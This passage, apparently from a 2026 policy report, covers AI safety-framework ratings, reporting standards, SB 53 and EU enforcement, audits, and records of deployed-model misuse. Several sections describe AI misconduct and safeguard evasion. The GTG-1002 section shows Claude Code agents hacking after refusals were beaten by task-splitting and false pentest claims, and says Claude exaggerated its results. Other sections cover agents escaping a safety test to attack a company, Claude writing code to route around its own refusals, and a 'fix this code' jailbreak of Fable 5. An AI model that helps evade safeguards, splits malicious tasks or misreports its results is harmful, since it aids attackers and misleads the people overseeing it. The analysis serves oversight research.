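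Small differences within one rating mean little. Each of the four parts in Stelling and colleagues' study counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI would disappear if Anthropic scored four points lower on one part. Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasoning, so readers can check the scores.

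None of these ratings involve a look inside the company, so they will underrate a careful developer that publishes little and overrate one that promises much and does little. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model report, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests.

### What model reports leave out

Outsiders often can't tell from a developer's model report how good the tests were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that reports leave out basic details. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Others compare the model with "human" performance without saying how expert the humans were. OpenAI's report on o3 used a published biology test but changed the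 questions from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the result only if they know exactly what changed.

STREAM is a proposed reporting standard for automated tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Readers can also use the standard to grade a report.

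| Part of the checklist | Example of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which results would show that the model does or doesn't have the dangerous ability |
| Test | How many questions there were, and how the answers were graded |
| Model | Which version testers used, and with which safeguards on |
| Results | How many times testers ran the test, and how uncertain the score is |
| Comparison | How well people did, and under what conditions |
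| Interpretation | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

The last line is relevant to outside evaluators' complaints about short testing periods. A developer that had to publish the number of days between getting a test result and releasing the model would find it harder to treat the test as a formality.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave out any answers that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as the UK institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

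STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not the quality of the test, so a clear account of a poor test could get full marks, though readers could at least see that the test was poor. A reporting standard offers much less protection against dishonesty. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A company willing to do that could still complete every line of the template.

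### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A high score may not last either. Stelling and colleagues gave their top mark to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had described as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The new version says the company would not unilaterally hold back a model unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

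Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest protections alone. In place of the pledge, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

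The argument about competitors is a serious one, and it is the same prisoner's dilemma that supporters of mandatory rules describe. But Anthropic could have made this argument when it adopted the pledge in 2023. By 2026, competition had grown fiercer and its models were approaching the levels at which the pledge would have been most burdensome. This suggests that a voluntary promise to stop is least reliable when it is about to apply, though it doesn't show bad faith.

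The new condition would also be weak as a general rule, because if every developer promised to pause only when it was clearly ahead, none would have to pause in a close race. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let developers' standards decline together.

Other companies have weakened their promises with less explanation. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

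Binding law would not necessarily have prevented these changes. California's SB 53 lets the large developers it covers rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If California enforces only the compliance document, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and remain free to break them.

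### California's first year

The most prominent complaint under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, not to prevent misuse by customers.

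OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown the second ability in this model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that ability.

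OpenAI had written the framework, decided what the ambiguous passage meant, and run the tests. Outsiders could disagree with the company but had no way to check the evidence. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no fine appears to have followed.

There are no public figures yet on how many safety incidents developers have reported to California. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. A low number would not show that little had gone wrong, because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not be included.

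*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, argues that California needs to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The state also still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks must be and how officials should sort the reports they receive. A clearer rule about detail would make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex less common.

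### The EU's first requests for information

From 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office could demand information, and it used this power within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents companies that the AI Office supervises, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

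Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests for information from the Commission. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission at first named none of the companies. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

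The companies probably had to reply to the August letters, although Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". The letters went to developers of general-purpose models, who Mondaq says can be fined for ignoring a request as well as for answering it badly. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August, and dpa describes those sent to Chinese companies as binding. Different articles of the Act cover some other AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and Mondaq explains that under those a company may ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. A company fined for silence might therefore cite the letters' title in its defence.

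By early December no fine or order had followed. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. It received their replies on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

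Any case would have to settle whether the law covers models a company is still testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say current rules don't apply to research and testing. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also dispute the Act's reach.

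The AI Office prefers technical talks with developers to using its formal powers. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says that this did not change in August. Talks can solve problems faster than a lawsuit, and companies may be franker in private, but outsiders can't tell from the talks whether a company changed anything. A Commission spokesman said the rules had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express.

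### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its enforcement powers began, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Later reports give slightly lower numbers, with 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 125 in the whole office (The New Indian Express, October).

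The safety unit has about 40 specialists to question more than 30 companies, some of which release several models a year. A study by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Benifei also wants more technical staff and political backing for the office.

More staff would not remove every obstacle. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. It took months for the EU to test Mythos, and American export controls added to the delay. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again, and that Europe might hesitate to use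 its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology.

### Mandatory and voluntary compliance compared

The available evidence covers different promises and different companies, so it can't show that one kind of rule produces more compliance than the other.

| Promise or duty | Binding? | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No | Companies averaged a little over half on public evidence |
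| Publishing a safety framework after Seoul | No | 12 companies published one; Stelling and colleagues list six that did not |
| EU summary of training data | Yes | More than 30 companies had not published one by August 2026 |
| California's duty to follow one's own framework | Yes | One prominent complaint, which OpenAI disputes; no known fine |

The EU's rule that developers publish a summary of their training data is the most useful example of a binding duty, because anyone can see whether a company has done so. The duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could issue fines. More than 30 companies had still not complied when that year ended, though some may not have been late, since the Act gives developers until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began. The number of companies the duty covers is also unclear, so nobody can calculate a compliance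 rate. Still, the episode suggests that many companies may not comply with a legal duty when no regulator can enforce it.

The largest developers have a better record. The Commission says most developers of the riskiest models have signed the EU's code of practice and are putting it into effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so in July, when the Commission could not yet fine them. They may have acted out of duty, or because they knew it would be able to fine them within days.

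Binding rules can also make compliance harder for the public to see. Voluntary frameworks and model reports are public, so researchers can score them. But under the EU's rules, most safety information goes to the AI Office in confidence, so a developer's compliance might improve a lot without any outside rating showing it.

Stelling and colleagues' rating could support a fairer comparison, because they intend to keep their criteria fixed. A researcher could score the same 12 companies again and see whether those covered by SB 53 improved more than the others. But with so few companies, one unusual developer could decide the result, and the EU's rules also apply to many of them. The ratings also measure what companies promise, so someone would still have to check what they do.

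### What a proper audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what third-party auditors would need to establish what companies actually do. They would first need access to non-public information, because companies choose what to publish. Depending on the audit's purpose, this might include the model's internal workings, records of its training and the company's use of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors might examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read the test results on the model's independence and asked staff how they had understood the framework before the release.

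Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not only its released models, since a model used only internally can also cause harm. They cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers.

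Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much confidence they give. The lowest level, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and mostly concerns a particular system. The researchers recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which requires more internal information and covers risks across the company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and the researchers call for research and trials to make them possible.

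Auditors also have to be independent of the companies they audit. The proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers. The field is small enough for such conflicts of interest to matter. Dean Ball, one of the proposal's authors, worked at a think tank when he signed it and has since joined OpenAI, according to the notes in *Trust but Verify*. Some of the other authors belong to organisations that might sell audits, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions.

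Payment is the hardest part of auditors' independence to fix, because an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors. They also call for a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that would supervise AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The December agreement between the White House and six developers includes none of these measures.

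An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Subjects that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, might need only periodic review. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another check, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes.

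Audits like these would be expensive, and few people are qualified to do them. Under the proposal, governments would create demand by requiring audits when they buy AI systems, and by deciding quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. A company that had to buy separate insurance would have a reason to show the insurer a good audit.

An audit is of limited use if the standards it checks are weak. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. A company with a vague framework that promised very little would pass even a perfect audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. That would require agreed standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

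## Records of misuse in deployed models

Outsiders rely mostly on developers to learn how people use a model after its release, because few others can see the conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish case studies of customers they have caught misusing their models. These include details that no experiment could supply, such as what an attacker did in the days after losing an account. But the companies choose the cases, and outsiders can seldom check them.

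### Accounts, actors and detection

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The users it describes include suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware companies, propaganda offices and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic calls the cases in the report its most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

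The number of accounts in a case reveals little about the number of people involved.

| Case in Anthropic's report | Accounts | Who was using them |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh | 29 | One person |
| Surveillance tools for Iranian security agencies | 16 | Two linked units |
| Grant application for research on smallpox-like viruses | 1 | A reseller with more than a dozen customers |
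| Claude's answers passed off as those of the Chinese model Kimi | 5,380 | Moonshot, Kimi's developer, through a proxy service |

One malware writer used a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, made one improvement to his program, and then abandoned the account, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025). The later a developer caught him, the more bans it would record.

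Automated filters and in-house investigators found most of the cases Anthropic describes, but outsiders supplied some important leads. A group that tracks Russian mercenaries led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling frauds. The lead in that case came from WhatsApp. Some users gave themselves away, such as the Iranian propagandists who hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their employers in conversations with Claude.

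Misuse through stolen access is harder to detect. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys (the passwords that let software use a model) that belonged to Anthropic's customers, so his requests were mixed in with theirs. Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to sign up.

### How far the models helped

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was still seeing attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A month later Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in active use that used AI while running and changed its own behaviour. Google has since reported the first zero-day exploit (code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. It thinks its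 discovery of the exploit may have prevented a large attack.

Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that models mainly replace labour. A hacktivist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and breached at least 14, work that would previously have needed a team. His methods, like those in the other hacking cases, were mostly familiar. Over two weeks, a dating-app company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed that the company was charging people who thought they were talking to humans.

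More output often did not lead to more harm. An advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similarly little response to posts about data centres and tariffs from two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the test firing seems to have failed. Anthropic estimated that Claude's part in a researcher's plans to adapt bird flu to mammals was mostly clerical.

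These judgements about uplift have no comparison group, so investigators have to guess what each user would have done without the model. A developer's interests also conflict, because a dramatic case shows that its monitoring works and its model is powerful, but also that the model helped a criminal.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

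A human operator chose the target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small tasks for several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These instances mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

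Claude's trained refusals failed because the operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and because each task looked legitimate by itself. Monitoring across many requests caught the campaign because the activity was so sustained, but only after the group had started its attacks and some organisations had been affected. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims.

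Dividing a malicious task into smaller requests could still weaken a model's safeguards in 2026. When an Iranian user asked Claude directly for obviously malicious software, it refused nine times out of ten. It refused less consistently once he split the work into ordinary web-development requests over several sessions. Most laboratory tests of safeguards score one answer at a time, so they can miss this weakness.

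Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. In an Ars Technica article that November, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers got so much cooperation from models that often obstruct ordinary researchers. Others compared the system with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has automated parts of attacks for two decades. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

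The lack of checkable evidence was a more serious problem. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let others look for the same attacker. It did publish them for several cases in its 2026 report. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, which weakens the headline claim. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the group had to check everything.

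The 80–90% figure is the model's share of the work, not a measure of how much more the group achieved by using it. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and a well-funded state team could probably have broken into some of the same targets without Claude. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm better safeguards would have prevented, though it is strong evidence that a skilled group could get past the safeguards of the time.

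### What banned users did next

Some banned users came back quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

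Anthropic closed the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. He then changed the platform so that biology requests went to more permissive models from the start, and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude edited the results.

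This fits economists' description of displacement almost exactly, but the record does not show the effect on harm. Anthropic did not report how useful the competitor's answers were, so the virologists may have received equal help, worse help or none.

Other users had replacement accounts or AI models ready before they lost an account. In 2025, OpenAI found that attackers increasingly used several AI models, and that a probably Russian influence operation it had disrupted earlier had returned. In 2026, OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender, and Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya on its own service. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it said Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning and train its own models, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

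Banning a user cannot stop software that already runs elsewhere. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses AI models on the agency's own computers, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's engineering help but left the platform running. The Yemeni group had likewise built simulation tools that it could use offline.

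Evidence also suggests that freely available models are imperfect substitutes for ChatGPT and Claude. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, although they could have downloaded capable Chinese models. Criminals steal and resell access to Claude, which would be pointless if free models were as good for their purposes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

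A block may also push someone to a weaker model instead of an equivalent one. Anthropic's filters kept the bird-flu researcher on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the company's least capable models. He still got some help, but probably much less than a newer model would have given him.

Published misuse cases are not enough to estimate the displacement rate, which the earlier worked example assumed to be 50%. The cases consist of people who returned after a ban and were noticed. When someone doesn't return, the developer can't see whether they gave up or moved to a private model.

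### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok provides the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, because the chatbot posted its images publicly on X, which has the same owner. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any picture on the site. Users replied to photographs of women, asking Grok to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the edited images beneath the original posts.

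According to The New York Times, Grok posted about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, 14 times as many. Three independent estimates covered the sexual images among them:

| Who counted | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher on deepfakes | 24 hours, 5–6 January | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
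| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

The estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted images of women, while the campaign group also counted images of men and children and included people in swimwear. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. Its estimate that about 23,000 images appeared to show children would correspond to only about 100 images in the sample. The group did not examine users' requests, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from invented ones.

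X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. In the same days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

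The New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply after the first restriction. After the second, the public account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Nine Reuters reporters asked the private chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often adding that the person had not consented. It still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. The samples were small, so the drop could be due to chance. Competing chatbots refused the same kinds of request.

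The evidence that the restrictions reduced public images is better than any available for hacking or weapons. The number fell sharply within days of a known action, and outsiders counted the images. Fading interest probably explains some of the fall, but is unlikely to explain most of it because the fall was so sudden. The evidence for a fall in the total number of images is much weaker, because nobody outside the company could count what people made privately, and users blocked on X could turn to Grok's own app.

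The counts also can't show which pressure led the company to act, because public anger, threats from several governments and the company's own judgement all came into play within two weeks. The episode supports the claim that restricting a feature reduces misuse, and is at least consistent with the claim that regulators can make a company do it.

### Prosecutions and incident databases

Courts test the evidence in criminal cases, unlike the evidence in company reports, but such cases are few and slow. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for creating ransomware with the help of generative AI. He had no professional background in computing and used free chatbots. Cases like his confirm that AI can help an amateur commit a crime, but they can't show how often this happens, since prosecutors often have no reason to record the use of AI.

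The public databases count many more cases but mostly depend on what others have disclosed. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, has an entry on GTG-1002 made up of press coverage of Anthropic's announcement. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a standard catalogue of hacking methods, describes the same events, though it calls the group only "likely China nexus". Both entries rely on Anthropic's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

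Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The figure covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and it depends on how many journalists write about AI. It is therefore a poor measure of how often misuse occurs, though the database is useful for finding cases.

Counts of reported child sexual abuse material can be a misleading measure of AI misuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, recorded 67,000 involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking data for training its models. Most of the increase therefore came from one company's search of its training data, not from offenders using AI to make images.

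### Why the records give no effect size

Bans have the same problem. Suppose a developer bans 100 malicious users one year and 150 the next. All of these invented histories fit:

| What happened | Malicious users | Share detected | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if misuse grew | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
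| Second year, if misuse fell and detection doubled | 750 | 20% | 150 |

The second and last rows have the same published figure, even though the safeguards failed to limit misuse in the second and may have reduced it in the last. Only the developer could estimate the missing columns, and it would still have to guess how much misuse it had missed.

Developers favour cases that are new or instructive, which also distorts the record. An increase in autonomous attacks between two reports could therefore reflect a change in what investigators find interesting. The reports include only misuse that developers detect, so careful attackers are less likely to appear in them.

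A lack of recorded cases is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found no hacking operations on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Stronger safeguards may explain this, as Anthropic suggests, but so may limited access. Fable became public only in June 2026, Anthropic then switched it off for a time, and few organisations had access to Mythos. Attackers may also have been satisfied with older models that refused less.

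### Data that would help

The most useful addition would be a regular review of randomly chosen conversations, using the same definition of misuse each time. It would show whether misuse was becoming more common among all users, not just those investigators pursued. Misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 broke the rules, reviewers would find only about ten cases in 100,000 conversations. They could reduce the work by oversampling conversations that a filter had flagged, then adjusting the totals to correct for the oversampling.

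Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to research institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating that search every few months, and publishing even the dull results, would show how this activity changes over time. The search would still miss customers whose conversations the company has promised not to keep.

A method biologists use to count animals can also estimate how many cases of misuse go unreported. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 50 operations in a year, outside investigators find 20, and five appear on both lists. Monitoring found a quarter of the outsiders' cases, so if the two searches were independent, its 50 would be about a quarter of the total, or 200. Both searches probably find careless attackers more easily, which would make 200 too low. To use this method, companies would have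 to record which cases they found before receiving a tip.

To measure how many banned users move to other models, developers would need to compare the people they ban. They already share technical traces for individual investigations. An independent body could match these traces in disguised form and publish how many banned users appeared at another company within a set period, such as 90 days. This count would miss people who moved to open-weight models.

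Victims are probably the best source of evidence on harm itself. Companies that investigate break-ins could record in a standard form whether they found signs of AI use, how strong those signs were and how much damage the attack did. Google already combines evidence from Gemini with investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

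Developers could also learn more from safeguards they introduce anyway. A company could switch on a new fraud filter for a random half of accounts first, then compare later complaints and bans between the two halves. Reviewers would have to judge cases without knowing which half they came from, because the filter's alerts would otherwise distort the comparison. Nobody should test safeguards against biological weapons this way, but for common frauds, delaying the filter for half the accounts by a few weeks would do little harm, and the test would give the first real estimate of how much misuse a safeguard prevents.

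## Three cases from 2026: a recall, a breach during testing and a cancelled release

A well-documented case makes it possible to ask at each step what people would have done without the test or rule, because the order of events is known. Three cases from 2026 have enough detail for this. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI safety test and attacked a real company, and OpenAI cancelled a release after its own tests. Neither a single case nor published records can show how much misuse a rule prevents.

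### The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

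The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. But experts had got past some of the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

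On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past a safeguard. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, told the government before it told Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

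Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they didn't describe. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it ended access for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script that tried the model every minute and found that it stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

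#### What the researchers had done

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes Amazon's report in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic gave her the report, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs worked. Moussouris says defenders do this work every day. Such a script can also help an attacker, because checking a repair usually means trying to trigger the flaw.

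When Anthropic reran the examples on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weakest. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But dozens of security practitioners wrote in an open letter that other models could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris noted that colleagues who shared her view had not yet read Amazon's report.

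#### The government's reasons

The fullest public account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, who based it on conversations with people inside and outside government. He said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak of the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from reaching Mythos-level hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition.

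Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it had produced, while officials seem to have been more concerned about what else the model could do. One official told Axios that other models didn't reach the level Mythos had set. If one harmless-sounding phrase got past the filter, another might get the model to produce something that no weaker model could. Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule that out, but Amazon's report didn't show it.

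The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users could already use some of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may be the reason. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but barred access for foreign nationals of every country and didn't explain which military uses the department feared. Plaintiffs argued in a lawsuit filed on 23 June that giving someone access to a model over the internet isn't an export at all.

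Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

#### The return

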